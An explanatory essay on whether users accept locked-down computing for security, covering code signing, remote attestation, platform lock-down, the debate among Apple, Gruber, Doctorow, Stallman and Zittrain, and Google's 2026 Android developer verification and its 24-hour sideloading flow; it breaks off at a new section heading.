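# Whether users accept locked-down computing in exchange for security

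## What a locked-down computer is and what would count as accepting one

A locked-down computer, or locked-down device, by default runs only software that someone other than its user has approved. The approver is usually the manufacturer, as with Apple's iPhone, but on a managed device it is the employer or school that controls the settings and software. Games consoles have worked this way since the 1980s, while most home computers of that period ran any program the owner loaded. Smartphones brought locked-down computing to the general public. Apple counts more than 2.5 billion of its devices in active use and Google more than 3 billion Android devices, according to MobiLoud's *Android vs iOS Market Share*, a compilation by a company that builds apps.

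Manufacturers defend the lock mainly on grounds of security, because a malicious program can't steal a password if it can't run. In exchange, owners give up some control, since the same lock stops them from running software that the manufacturer has rejected or never seen. People disagree about whether users accept that exchange, partly because "accept" can describe several quite different attitudes, and partly because some devices are locked much more firmly than others. The answer also matters for computation oversight, meaning rules or mechanisms by which an authority can check or limit what people use computers for. Locked phones are one of the few cases in which billions of people already live with such a limit, although it was set by a company rather than a government.

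### How the lock works

The lock relies on digital signatures. A software maker generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can share. To sign a program, the maker uses a hash function to reduce the file to a short fingerprint, then computes a signature from the fingerprint with the private key. Any device that holds the public key can recompute the fingerprint and test whether the signature matches. If even one bit of the program has changed, the test fails, and nobody without the private key can produce a new signature that passes. The test establishes who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since, but whether the program is safe depends on how carefully the holder of the private key decides what to sign.

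An attacker who could replace the program that does the checking would defeat all of this, so manufacturers start the checks in hardware. On an iPhone, as Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes, the processor first runs code from the Boot ROM, a read-only memory whose contents are fixed when the chip is made. The Boot ROM holds Apple's public key, which it uses to check the bootloader, iBoot, a small program that starts the operating system. iBoot then checks the kernel, the system's core, before running it. (Phones with an A9 chip or older have one more stage between the Boot ROM and iBoot.) The cellular modem and the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards encryption keys, go through similar checks. If the bootloader fails its check, the phone stops in a recovery mode, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore it to factory settings.

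Apple can update the bootloader and the kernel whenever it likes, but the Boot ROM will not run a bootloader that anyone else has altered, according to MIT PDOS's *case study* of iPhone security, a set of university course notes. Under this chain of checks, an owner who wants to add a feature to the operating system faces the same obstacle as someone who wants to plant spyware in it.

Once the kernel is running, it applies the same rule to apps. An iPhone runs only code whose signature leads back to Apple, and Apple ordinarily grants that signature to apps it has reviewed for its App Store. For nearly all iPhone owners, the store is therefore the only source of apps. Sideloading means installing an app from anywhere other than the device's official app store. One way to do it is through an alternative app store, which is one that the maker of the phone's operating system does not run. Where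 Apple permits apps from outside its own store, it usually still requires notarization, a baseline check much lighter than full App Store review.

Some owners instead remove the software restrictions themselves. On an iPhone this is called jailbreaking, and it is done without Apple's permission, typically by exploiting a security flaw in the kernel. Rooting, the Android equivalent, gives the user full administrative control of the phone. Many Android manufacturers let the owner unlock the bootloader, so rooting can begin with a step the manufacturer supports, while a jailbreak lasts only until Apple fixes the flaw and the owner installs the fix.

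Remote attestation lets a device prove cryptographically to a remote service what software it is running, so the service can refuse devices that are not locked down. Suppose a customer opens a banking app. The bank's server sends the phone a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer. A protected part of the phone's hardware holds a private key that traces back to the manufacturer. It uses this key to sign a statement containing the number and facts recorded at start-up, such as whether the bootloader is locked and whose key signed the operating system. The server checks the signature, and the bank decides whether to continue. On Android, many services rely on Google's Play Integrity system, which assesses the phone and the app and returns a verdict.

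Attestation matters for acceptance because it gives owners a reason not to unlock their devices. A device may have a supported way to lift the lock, such as a developer setting, but an owner who uses it may then find that a banking or payment app no longer works on the phone.

### The main platforms, from strictest to loosest

The table orders six operating systems by how firmly they lock the device. The shares come from StatCounter, a web-analytics company. MobiLoud reports the phone shares, which cover January to September 2026. Linuxiac's *Windows Drops Under 60% in Global Desktop OS Share for the First Time in Years* reports the desktop and laptop shares, which are for June 2026. StatCounter calculates the two groups separately, so phone and desktop percentages cannot be added together.

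| Platform | What runs by default | Who holds the keys | Way out | Share of use, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Apple's system; apps from the App Store | Apple | None for the operating system. Alternative app stores where a law obliges Apple to allow them, as in the EU. Owners can also install apps they compile themselves | 31.3% of phones |
| ChromeOS | Google's system; web apps and apps from Google Play | Google | Developer mode, which erases the device's data and shows a warning at every start. A school or employer can disable it | 1.2% of desktops |
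| Android | The phone maker's system; apps from Google Play or the maker's own store | The phone maker for the system, Google for its store | A setting that permits sideloading, to which Google attached new conditions in 2026. On some models, an unlockable bootloader | 68.5% of phones |
| macOS | Apple's system; apps from the App Store, and notarized apps from anywhere | Apple | A setting that opens an app Apple has not checked. A lower security level that lets other operating systems start | 16.4% of desktops |
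| Windows | Almost any program, with a warning screen for unfamiliar ones | Microsoft and the PC's maker, for start-up only | The owner can switch off the start-up check on most PCs | 56.6% of desktops |
| Desktop Linux | Any program | The user | No lock to lift | 4.4% of desktops |

The first four are locked-down devices by the definition above, and ordinary Windows and Linux machines are not. A warning screen, a message during installation that the software may be harmful, leaves the decision with the user. In practice, the iPhone is much more restrictive than the rest. Apple makes both the Mac and the iPhone, and they check their system software in much the same way, but only a Mac owner can overrule Apple in the settings.

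StatCounter's percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. It counts page views on websites that carry its tracking code, so a computer in constant use counts for more than one that is rarely used. In June, StatCounter could not identify the operating system behind 21.45% of desktop page views, up from 9.17% a year before, according to CNews' *Доминированию Windows конец?* (2026). If those page views are excluded, Windows has a share of about 72%, and its widely reported fall of nearly 14 points in a year becomes a fall of about five.

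Later StatCounter readings were stranger. TecnoAndroid's *macOS triplica la quota di mercato, Windows crolla di 15 punti* reports that the Mac's share rose from 5.71% in June to 15.08% in August, and suggests that a new laptop, the MacBook Neo, may be the reason. But the June figure seems to omit the larger group of Macs that StatCounter files under "OS X", an older name for the same system, so relabeling could account for much of the jump. Linux reached 10.65% in the same period, but Harper (2026) reported in *Linux Desktop Market Share Surge Past 10% May Be AI Bot Driven* that bots might be responsible. StatCounter has since corrected some anomalous summer readings, and IlSoftware.it's *Linux cresce tra i videogiocatori* gives Linux 5.66% for October, with a three-month average of 5.1%. Even that is probably not growth, because Linux already had about 5.6% in June when unidentified traffic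 is excluded. A swing of a few points in these series is weak evidence that users have changed their minds about anything, including locked-down computing.

### Four meanings of acceptance

Suppose a person uses an iPhone every day and never tries to get around its restrictions. That person accepts the restrictions in some sense, but at least four attitudes would produce the same behavior.

A user may prefer the lock. For example, a woman might buy her father an iPhone because it is harder for a caller posing as his bank to talk him into installing malware on it. If Apple offered an unlocked version at the same price, she would still choose the locked one, and she might well pay extra for it.

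Or the person may be indifferent to the lock. Someone who uses a phone for messages, maps and photographs may know that apps come only from Apple's store and never have wanted one that was not there. This user would value locked and unlocked versions equally and choose whichever was slightly cheaper.

Many people may not know that their device is locked down. To a teenager whose first computer was a phone, the App Store is just where apps come from. This user has no opinion about the lock yet, and may form one if a favorite game disappears from the store. Until then, they should not be counted as either accepting or rejecting it.

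Finally, a person may dislike the lock but put up with it because they have no alternative. For example, someone who would prefer a phone with an independent operating system may buy an iPhone or Android phone because their bank's app will not run on the independent system and their employer's sign-in app exists only for those two. A pupil with a school laptop is in a similar position, but did not buy the device.

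People with these four attitudes react differently when circumstances change. If a cheap and convenient way out appears, the commuter takes it, but the daughter does not want it on her father's phone. If the manufacturer tightens the lock, the commuter may protest, the user who never minded won't care unless a favorite app disappears, and the teenager's reaction is hard to predict. To use today's phones to predict how people would receive a new restriction, a researcher therefore needs to know roughly how many users hold each attitude, because a total for all four is of little help. People can also change attitudes or hold different ones toward different devices. For example, an engineer may want a locked phone and an open workstation.

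### What each kind of evidence can show

Economists distinguish stated preference, which is what people say they want, from revealed preference, which is what their choices suggest they want. Revealed preference is often trusted more because a phone costs hundreds of dollars and saying what you want costs nothing. But purchases are weak evidence of people's preferences about locks, as a little algebra shows.

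Let *v* be the dollar value a buyer places on the lock, positive for someone who wants it and negative for someone who would pay to remove it. Let *A* be the dollar value of the locked device's advantage over its best rival on everything else, including camera, battery, messaging and price. The buyer chooses the locked device whenever *A* + *v* > 0, so the purchase shows only that *v* > −*A*. If the locked phone is ahead by $200 on everything else, someone who would pay $150 to remove the lock still buys it, and that person looks the same in sales figures as someone who would pay $150 to keep it. If a buyer does not know about the lock, *v* plays no part in the decision. Likewise, Android's popularity does not show that its buyers care about sideloading.

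Phone market shares can change for reasons unrelated to users' views on locked-down computing. iPhones took 69% of US smartphone sales in the last quarter of 2025 and 51% in the second quarter of 2026, a change MobiLoud attributes to Apple's launch calendar. In the third quarter of 2026, the iPhone had its highest third-quarter share ever, 21% of worldwide sales, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. Total sales had fallen 16% in a year because of a memory chip shortage that hit the cheapest phones hardest, and most of those run Android. Android had 92% of sales in India and 46% in the United States that quarter. Differences in income and phone prices seem a much likelier explanation for that gap than a stronger preference for open software in India.

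Loyalty figures have the same weakness. MobiLoud cites the research firm CIRP's finding that 87% of US iPhone buyers in early 2026 were replacing an older iPhone. Those buyers may be content with the lock, but they may also not know about it, or may not want the nuisance of moving their photographs, purchased apps and family group chats.

Unlike sales figures, surveys can separate people who know about the lock from people who don't, because an interviewer can ask whether they know it exists before asking whether they like it. But respondents give up nothing by answering, and their answers depend heavily on wording. A question about "protection from malicious apps" and a question about "letting Apple decide what you may install" describe the same mechanism but are likely to draw different answers, especially from people who haven't thought about it before.

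In an experiment, a researcher varies the lock and holds the rest constant. Participants might choose between imaginary phones that differ in price, camera and openness, which gives an estimate of *v*, or they might see randomly assigned warning screens while installing an app. Random assignment lets the researcher attribute differences in behaviour to the lock. But the setting is artificial, and a participant who clicks through a warning in a laboratory is not risking any savings.

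Changes forced by law come closest to a natural test. When a regulator makes a manufacturer allow apps from outside the official store on phones that people already own, only the lock changes, and the camera, the price and the family chat stay the same. The number of people who then leave the official store is only a minimum for how many wanted to, because the manufacturer may add warnings and fees, and there may at first be little worth installing from elsewhere. Those who stay could still hold any of the four attitudes, including the fourth if leaving is awkward enough. Some of them may also be glad to have the option even if they never use it.

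## The case that users chose security, and the case that they had no real choice

Billions of people use locked-down phones. Defenders of the locks infer that most people want somebody else to decide which programs are safe. Critics reply that people wanted the phones, and that the locks came with them whether or not people liked the locks or even knew about them. Apple has made the defenders' case at greatest length and has an obvious interest in it, though several outside commentators agree. The critics include a novelist, a veteran programmer and dozens of civil-liberties groups. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, belongs to neither camp. He predicted in 2008 that users would come to want locks, but thought they would lose a great deal if they got them.

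### The case for letting someone else decide

In 2021, lawmakers in the United States and Europe were considering bills to make Apple allow sideloading. Apple responded in June with *Building a Trusted Ecosystem for Millions of Apps* (2021), and in October with a longer threat analysis, also called *Building a Trusted Ecosystem for Millions of Apps* (2021). Apple first argues that telling a safe app from a dangerous one is "a very difficult task even for experts". One of its examples is FakeSpy, which attacks Android phones. The victim gets a text message about a missed parcel, with a link to what looks like the postal service's tracking app. Once installed, the app requests access to text messages and contacts, then opens the postal service's real website, so everything seems to work. Meanwhile, it steals the data and texts the same message to the victim's contacts.

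Apple also cites research in which most iPhone users said they knew little or nothing about cybersecurity, and left the default security settings alone until something went wrong. Even among the few with expertise, about as many prioritized convenience as prioritized security. These findings support the claim that people need help with security, but they are weaker evidence that people want the restrictions, since someone who never opens the settings may not know the restrictions exist.

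But people can let others vet their software without being ignorant. Reason's *The PC Is Dead and Apple Is Evil* quotes the technology writer Timothy B. Lee, who compares computers to cars. Early machines required their owners to have specialized knowledge, but as the technology matures, most people would rather leave that knowledge to others. Lee expects that a small part of the market will always want full control, just as some drivers like a manual gearbox.

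In Daring Fireball's *Annotating Apple's Anti-Sideloading White Paper* (2021), the Apple commentator John Gruber argues that people with no technical skill install far more software on their phones than on their more powerful PCs, because a bad app can't ruin the phone and is easy to remove. He calls this "as close as we can get to proof" that Apple's model is popular. However, phones differ from PCs in many ways besides being locked down. Android phones would make a better comparison, because they allowed sideloading at the time, and their owners install plenty of apps too.

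On this view, anyone who dislikes a locked-down phone can buy a different one. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's head of user privacy, argued in an interview that people who want unreviewed apps can already get them on other platforms, so forcing sideloading onto the iPhone "is actually eliminating choice" (MacRumors, *Apple Executive Says Users Who Want App Sideloading Already Have That Option*, 2021). Dailey (2022) used the same argument against a US Senate bill in *Targeting App Stores Reduces Consumer Choice in the Market for Mobile Devices*, written for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank. Dailey argues that with one open system and one closed, people who like to customize their phones and people who would rather not assess every download can each buy what suits them. A law that opened both would leave cautious buyers without a closed system to choose. Dailey considers the cost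 of switching between the two "relatively low from an antitrust perspective".

Apple argues that cautious buyers couldn't just leave the new sideloading setting switched off, partly because other people may insist that they turn it on. Gruber gives the example of the monitoring software that universities make students install for remote exams, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, had criticized as surveillance. A student can refuse only by missing the exam. If iPhones run only reviewed apps, the university has to get its software past Apple or do without it on the iPhone. Sideloading is technically the user's choice, Gruber writes, "But socially and psychologically, it often isn't." In this argument, the lock protects people because they can't remove it, so nobody can pressure them into installing an app that the phone won't run.

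Apple also warned that criminals could imitate the App Store to trick people who never meant to leave it. In the June paper, quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Says Allowing Sideloading on iPhone Would Expose Users to Serious Privacy* (2021), Apple argued that sideloading would attract new investment in attacks on iPhones, which would endanger even owners who used only the App Store.

Most of this is a forecast, but Apple has some experience to draw on. Its Developer Enterprise Program lets a company distribute apps to its own employees without App Store review. Criminals bought the program's certificates on the black market and used them to spread malware. Facebook used its certificate to give members of the public, some as young as 13, an app that collected their browsing history, messages and location. Apple revoked the certificate in 2019. A warning about unknown developers would not have protected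 these users, because Facebook was a well-known company.

Even so, the defenders' own statements are a better argument for a difficult opt-out than for none. Apple allows sideloading on the Mac, and Neuenschwander justifies treating the phone differently by citing its microphone, its record of where its owner goes, and its owner's habit of constantly downloading new apps. Gruber admits he would turn on sideloading if his iPhone offered it. He suggests a "developer mode" requiring a paid account, at about $100 a year, because he thinks no swindler could talk a victim into signing up for one. Apple concedes in the October paper that Android's extra steps and warnings keep people from sideloading by accident.

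### The case that the lock came with the phone

In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk to a hackers' conference, the novelist and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) argues that a locked device is still a full computer, not a simpler kind of machine. He compares computers to wheels. Lawmakers can ban hands-free phones in cars because a car without one is still a car, but they can't ask for a wheel that works for everybody except bank robbers, because nobody knows how to make one. Similarly, a computer that can run any program can also run the one somebody wants to forbid. A manufacturer who wants to limit a device's uses therefore has to add software that blocks its owner's instructions, which makes the device, in Doctorow's words, "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box".

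"Spyware" fits some of his examples better than others. Sony put hidden software on six million music CDs to stop people from copying them, and a school district near Philadelphia issued laptops that photographed pupils in their homes. An iPhone's signature check, by contrast, doesn't involve spying on anyone. But his main complaint is that a distant party sets the rules, often without the user's knowledge and over the owner's objections. In *The Coming Civil War Over General Purpose Computers* (2012), he starts from the premise that computers in cars and pacemakers have to be trustworthy, and then discusses who decides what they do.

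A decade earlier, Richard Stallman, who founded the movement for software that its users may study, change and share, had attacked an industry plan for "trusted computing" in *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, a 2002 essay with later postscripts. Under the plan, a computer would hold cryptographic keys that its owner couldn't read, and companies could use those keys to control which programs ran and which files opened. Stallman called this "treacherous computing". His essay also contains two arguments about consent that apply well beyond that plan.

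One argument that users had no real choice is that a purchase can't show agreement to terms that change afterwards. Once people depend on a program, Stallman writes, "you are hooked and they know it; then they can change the deal."

People may also all switch to locked machines even though none of them wanted to. Stallman imagines that only a locked machine can read the latest Word documents. Suppose that every user would pay $50 to avoid such a machine, and that being unable to read any of one's contacts' files costs $100. If a share *p* of those contacts have switched, someone who keeps an open machine loses $100 × *p*, so switching pays once *p* is above one half. Nobody switches if nobody else has, but once everybody has switched, going back alone would save a person $50 and cost $100, so they all stay, each $50 worse off than at the start. Stallman concludes that people need to confront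 the matter together, as "a collective choice".

His forecasts have a mixed record, as he admits. In 2015 he wrote that the security chips in PCs had failed as a tool for remote attestation and were harmless. By 2022 he had changed his mind, because newer chips supported attestation and Google's system already stopped some banking apps from running on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android. Such blocking weakens the advice to buy a more open phone.

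Critics have further answers to the advice to switch phones. In *The personal computer is dead* (2011), Zittrain points out that people who move between iPhone and Android can't take their apps with them, and sometimes can't take their content either. Switching also only helps if the other phone stays open. In February 2026, 54 organizations, including the EFF, signed Keep Android Open's *Mandatory Developer Registration for Android App Distribution*, a letter asking Google to drop its plan to make developers register with it even if they never use its store. On the campaign's website, *Your phone is about to stop being yours*, the organizers say of Android's openness, "Millions chose Android for exactly that reason."

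The campaigners give no evidence that "millions" chose Android for its openness, and most buyers may have cared more about the price. Their complaint about timing is much harder to answer, because Google is changing the terms on phones that people already own, which is what Stallman warned of. Dailey argues that a law opening the iPhone takes something from people who want a closed phone. By the same reasoning, Google takes something from people who want an open phone when it tightens Android. Google does leave a way around the restrictions, but the campaigners consider it too slow and laborious for most people to finish.

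When Apple wrote its papers, it took up to 30% of what customers paid for apps and digital goods on the iPhone, and the lock made that commission hard to avoid. Gruber, who thinks Apple's security argument is sound, calls this a conflict of interest. He thinks Apple's 2020 dispute with Hey, a paid email service whose app was held up in review, had nothing to do with trustworthiness. Zittrain adds that Apple's reviewers rejected an app by Mark Fiore, a Pulitzer Prize-winning cartoonist, for "content that ridicules public figures", a decision Apple later reversed. Rejections like these don't protect anybody from malware. But Dailey notes that about 85% of the App Store's apps paid no commission at all, and Techdirt's *Is Mandated Sideloading The Answer To App Store Deplatforming?* points out that Steam, a store for PC games, also charged about 30%, although PC owners can install games from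 anywhere. The commission gives Apple a reason to keep the lock even where it does nothing for security, but it doesn't show that the security is a pretense.

The EFF objects to app gatekeeping as "an ever-expanding pathway to internet censorship", a phrase quoted by Keep Android Open, because a government that wants an app removed need only pressure the company that approves apps. The letter's signatories add that Android can protect people without a central approver. It already confines each app to its own data (sandboxing), asks the user before an app reaches the camera or contacts, and scans for malware. The campaigners say that registration identifies a program's author but doesn't make the code safer.

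Zittrain made a similar argument about the Mac. In CITP's *Applications and Appliances*, an interview for a Princeton research center, he said that Apple could sandbox programs with or without screening them first. His interviewer replied that the two go together, and the FakeSpy case suggests why. Victims granted the permissions the app asked for because they thought it came from the post office. A reviewer might notice that an app misrepresents who made it, which a sandbox can't detect.

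F-Droid, a store for free and open-source Android apps, objects to the word "sideloading", according to TechSpot's *F-Droid says Google's new rules intentionally block free and open-source apps*. People call the same act "installing" on any other computer, and F-Droid believes that companies coined "sideloading" to make it sound dangerous.

### Zittrain's forecast of 2008

Zittrain (2008) explained in *The Future of the Internet* how a public that liked open computers might give them up. He called a technology "generative" if outsiders could build on it in ways its makers had not foreseen. His main example was the Apple II of 1977. Sales of the computer soared before Apple learned that an outside programmer had put the first spreadsheet on sale for it. He called the first iPhone, which ran only Apple's own software, "sterile".

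Zittrain argues that generative machines undermine themselves. As long as people control what runs on their computers, criminals can trick them into running something harmful. As more people own computers and connect them to the internet, criminals earn more from such tricks. Eventually users tire of viruses and identity theft and start to prefer "some form of lockdown", and regulators speed up the process. A review in The American Prospect summarized two routes to that point: a slow loss of confidence or a single catastrophe. Zittrain expected the change to begin in schools, libraries and offices, where users don't own the computers. In Zittrain and Hundt's *The Future of the Internet* (2008), an exchange based on his book, he called the change a "mass movement towards – indeed, demand for – lockdown".

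So he agreed with the defenders about what many users want. He disagreed with them about the consequences, because each person who moves to a closed device gains safety, but everyone loses future inventions. He thought some locks were necessary, but wanted communities with a sense of public purpose to control them, rather than a single company or government.

His most important prediction came true. In a preface to the paperback, he described phones that run outside developers' apps only with the manufacturer's approval, and wrote that this was likely the future of computing. The iPhone has worked that way ever since, and most Android owners also get their apps from an official store. His first description of the iPhone soon became outdated. Stanford CIS (2008), a law-school center for internet policy, noted within months that Apple had opened the phone to outside developers, partly in response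 to outrage over its restrictions. If that is right, user complaints helped loosen Apple's control.

Zittrain was only partly right about PCs. Apple brought an app store to the Mac, and Zittrain (2015) wrote in a later essay, also called *The Future of the Internet*, that such stores were increasingly the only practical source of new software, even on PCs. Yet Windows and the Mac still run programs from anywhere. Adam Thierer, a critic of the book, had argued on the blog Technology Liberation Front that Zittrain posed a false choice, and that closed appliances and open systems could thrive together. Thierer's prediction has held up better for desktop computers.

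Governments ask Apple and Google to remove apps, but the European Union has also forced Apple to allow alternative app stores, the opposite of what Zittrain expected. In a newspaper column, *A fight over freedom at Apple's core*, Zittrain called Android "a canary in the digital coal mine" and asked whether its openness would survive if people loaded suspect apps. Google now cites security as its reason for the new installation rules.

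It is harder to say whether fear drove users to locked phones. No single catastrophe pushed PC owners to the iPhone, which succeeded from early on because of its screen and design. Zittrain called it a product of "both fashion and fear", and the spread of locked phones doesn't show how much each contributed. He also came to put more weight on habit, arguing in 2011 that one or two extra clicks are enough to put people off and that defaults are worth a lot of money. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, earned $121 million in 2010, or 97% of its revenue, from deals that set the default search engine in its browser.

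### What each view predicts

Three events would help distinguish between these accounts. Zittrain made some of the predictions in the table, and the rest are inferences from the reasons each side gives.

| If this happens | Defenders should expect | Critics should expect | Zittrain's account implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the official store becomes easy | Few leave by choice, mostly enthusiasts. Others leave because an employer or a swindler gets them to | Many ordinary users leave, wherever outside apps are cheaper or the store has refused something they want | Most stay with the default for as long as malware worries them |
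| An open platform closes | Most users don't mind, and some are relieved. Those who bought it for its openness lose out | Users protest but stay, because they have nowhere better to go | Users accept it, especially after a run of bad security news |
| The lock starts to watch its user | Users object, because they gave up control in order to be safe from snooping | Many never find out, and others can't leave, so use hardly falls | Users find that they have little power to resist, and governments ask for access |

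Sales figures would not settle the cases in the last two rows. If people kept their phones after Google tightened restrictions on Android, or after a manufacturer began to inspect their files, one side would conclude that they accepted the change and the other that they had no alternative. Protests, surveys and the behavior of people who did have an alternative would be more informative.

Defenders of locked-down computing might also disagree among themselves about systems that monitor their users. Apple presents its restrictions as a protection for privacy, so its customers would have good reason to feel cheated if it monitored them. Lee argues only that people like to leave technical judgments to experts, and someone who trusts the expert might accept some monitoring too.

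### Where the disagreement lies

Defenders and critics of locked-down computing disagree most deeply about why users accept it. Defenders think people would keep the restrictions if they were priced separately, while critics think most users would not pay for them or have never noticed them.

Each side can also explain an unfavorable count of how many people leave the official store. Techdirt remarked in 2021 that few Americans sideloaded even on Android, which allowed it. Defenders take this as a sign that users are content. Critics blame the warnings and extra steps, but they need to say how easy leaving would have to be before they accepted a low number as evidence against them. Defenders have a similar problem with a high number, because they can cite Apple's prediction that people would leave under pressure or by mistake.

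It therefore matters who leaves, and why. Lee's theory already allows for enthusiasts leaving, but if parents and pensioners leave to get a cheaper subscription or a game that Apple rejected, the critics' case becomes much stronger. If they leave because their employer's app has moved, Gruber was right about social pressure.

The two sides also dispute whether the security is real and how much of it depends on locking devices down. Stallman is unusual among the critics because his case doesn't depend on the answer. He says the benefits that supporters claim for trusted computing are "often correct, just not important", a view that malware statistics could not refute. Most of the other critics argue that sandboxing, permissions and scanning would protect people nearly as well, which is a factual claim that evidence could disprove.

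Finally, the two sides differ on whether people who accept a locked phone would also accept computation oversight. In 2011, Doctorow predicted that industries and regulators far more powerful than Hollywood would ask for computers that run every program "except the ones that scare and anger us". He mentioned self-driving cars, gene sequencers, and radios that new software can retune to interfere with air traffic control. He admitted that some of these programs would frighten him too, and that people who wanted limits would find a receptive audience. But he thought bans would fail, and every attempt to enforce them would put spyware on people's machines.

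The defenders' argument doesn't carry over easily to government oversight of computation, because it depends on buyers who choose a company to protect them, can switch to another, and benefit personally. Oversight would usually apply to everyone and mainly protect people other than the user, so a woman can be glad that Apple vets her father's apps without agreeing to such oversight. If the critics are right, a few phone manufacturers can make billions of people comply with a restriction. That would make oversight easier to impose, but it would be little evidence of whether the public would vote for it.

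## A locked default with a way out: Android's new installation rules

A manufacturer can also lock every device by default and let a determined owner remove the lock with some time or trouble. Gruber's $100 developer mode was one version of this compromise. People who want the lock or have never noticed it keep it, and people who resent it pay once to remove it. But somebody else may push the owner into unlocking, a problem Gruber raised about exam software. Unlocking therefore has to be hard enough to stop someone acting under another person's pressure without deterring an owner who really wants to do it.

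Google has been building such a system for Android since 2025. It began with a much stricter plan.

### Why a delay might defeat a swindler

Matthew Forsythe, who directs product management for Android app safety, makes Google's case for the compromise in *Android developer verification* (2026). He describes phone scams in which the caller threatens the victim with financial ruin, legal trouble or harm to a relative, and offers an app as the remedy. The caller then stays on the line and dictates every step, including which warnings to dismiss, so that the victim has no time to think or ask anyone else.

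A warning screen is nearly useless here because the caller can calmly explain it away, and adding more screens only lengthens the call. Restarting the phone ends the call and any remote-control session. Few callers can then keep a person frightened through a day-long delay, during which the victim may sleep, talk to a relative or ring the bank. *Google Introduces Advanced Flow for Sideloaded APK Installations to Enhance Android Security* (2026), from Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, gives the same reason for the delay.

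The same one-day wait is a minor nuisance for an owner who wants an independent map app, provided it happens only once. Over four years with a phone, it is one day in about 1,460. A fee like Gruber's is less effective at separating these owners from scam victims, because people who believe they are about to lose their savings may pay much more than $100.

The argument applies only to scams that depend on rushing the victim. A criminal who has spent weeks on a false romance or investment can easily wait another day, and many scams need no app because the victim transfers the money directly. Forsythe cites a survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance in which 57% of adults had experienced a scam in the past year, with worldwide losses of $442 billion. Those figures include scams of every kind, so they don't measure how much a delay on installing apps could save.

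### From a ban to a way out

In August 2025, Google vice president Suzanne Frey announced the stricter plan in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (Frey, 2025). Certified devices, which ship with Google's own apps and services, would install only apps from developers who had verified their identity with Google. Frey compared this to an airport ID check, which confirms who a traveler is without searching the bags. Google had found that anonymous developers quickly released new malicious apps after it took down their old ones. Frey also cited Google's own finding of over 50 times more malware from sideloading sources on the internet than on Google Play.

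Under the plan, a developer who distributes apps outside Google Play pays $25 and gives Google a legal name, address, email, phone number and, in some cases, a government ID. The developer then registers each app's package name, the identifier that distinguishes it from every other Android app, and proves ownership of the key that signs it. A new system service on the phone checks that registration when somebody installs the app. Google doesn't review the app itself, so the rule is less strict than the iPhone's. But the phone's owner had no setting to turn the check off. Google exempted installs from a computer and apps that an organization distributes to its managed devices through its own store.

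Google planned to start in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, which it said were particularly affected by these scams. Frey quoted praise from Brazil's banking federation and from the Indonesian and Thai digital affairs ministries. Banks and governments see the cost of fraud but lose little if an amateur's app stops working.

The objections came from people who write and distribute such apps. The app store F-Droid called the plan an "existential" threat. By early November, the Keep Android Open campaign was urging consumers and developers to appeal to their national regulators, according to Anadolu Agency's *Google’s new Android developer verification scheme to enter force next year* (2025). On November 13, Sameer Samat, the president of Android, promised an "advanced flow" that would let experienced users install apps from unverified developers. Jacobs reports in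 *Android won't kill sideloading after all* that Samat credited feedback from students and "power users", and that Google also promised a lighter type of account for students and hobbyists.

Google published the steps in March 2026, months after making its main concession. By March the campaign's petition had more than 82,000 signatures, according to the Czech Lupa.cz report *Petice za otevřený Android radí uživatelům v Česku*. That is about one for every 37,000 Android devices. The protesters' role as developers probably mattered more than their number, since a platform depends on people who write software for it. Most Android owners may never have heard of the dispute, so their silence shouldn't count as support for either side.

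The first phase was also narrower than planned. In June, Forsythe's second post, *Android developer verification* (2026), limited it to seven stores: Google Play and those of Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion. Enforcement began on September 30. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) presented it as new barriers for sideloaders in the four countries. But according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, people who download an app from a website, or from a store outside the seven, will see no change until 2027.

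Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reports that the global rollout starts in January 2027 with the same seven distributors and extends to every installation source over several months. The four countries offer little evidence yet about the compromise, because Google Play has verified developers since 2023 and owners who sideload directly haven't needed the advanced flow. Low use of the flow in Brazil would not mean that few people want it, and a fall in Brazilian scams this autumn would not show that the 24-hour wait works.

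### The advanced flow, step by step

Google began releasing the flow in August 2026. Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android’s controversial new sideloading flow* (2026) describes the version that reached phones, which works as follows:

1. The owner turns on Developer Options, a hidden settings menu, by finding the phone's build number and tapping it seven times.
2. In that menu, the owner switches on "Allow apps from unverified developers" and unlocks the setting with the phone's usual screen lock.
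3. The phone asks whether anyone is pressuring the owner to do this, and the owner confirms that nobody is.
4. The owner restarts the phone.
5. The owner waits 24 hours.
6. The owner returns to the setting, confirms the change with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and allows unverified apps either for seven days or indefinitely.
7. After that, the phone still shows a warning screen before installing such an app, with a button marked "Install anyway".

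Keep Android Open divides the process more finely and counts nine steps. Most of them wouldn't stop a determined caller, who can dictate the taps and tell the victim how to answer the question about pressure. The caller can also ring back after the restart, so the protection comes mainly from the wait.

Google has made the process less burdensome in several ways. Owners can turn Developer Options off afterwards, which matters because some banking apps won't run while that menu is on. Anyone who turns the flow off has ten minutes to turn it back on without waiting another day. In late March, Forsythe confirmed that owners could transfer the permission to a new phone. After that, Android Authority's *Google just gave Android power users a huge sideloading win* (2026) dismissed the controversy as "a big nothingburger".

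But the carry-over also weakens the defense against scams. Suppose a man goes through the flow in 2027 to install one map app and chooses "indefinitely". If a scammer calls him in 2029, when he may have a different phone, a warning screen will be the only barrier to installing malware. The seven-day option avoids this, but he would have to repeat the whole process whenever the map app needed an update.

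The rules will cause update problems even for owners who never meant to unlock anything. Once they apply to apps from all sources, a phone will block updates to an unregistered app unless the owner has turned on the flow or installs the update from a computer. Mishaal Rahman, who manages Google's relations with Android enthusiasts, defended this by pointing out that an app already on the phone could later receive a malicious update. That danger is real, but the rule also blocks security fixes for harmless apps, and their users may not know why the updates have stopped.

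### Installs from a computer, and accounts for hobbyists

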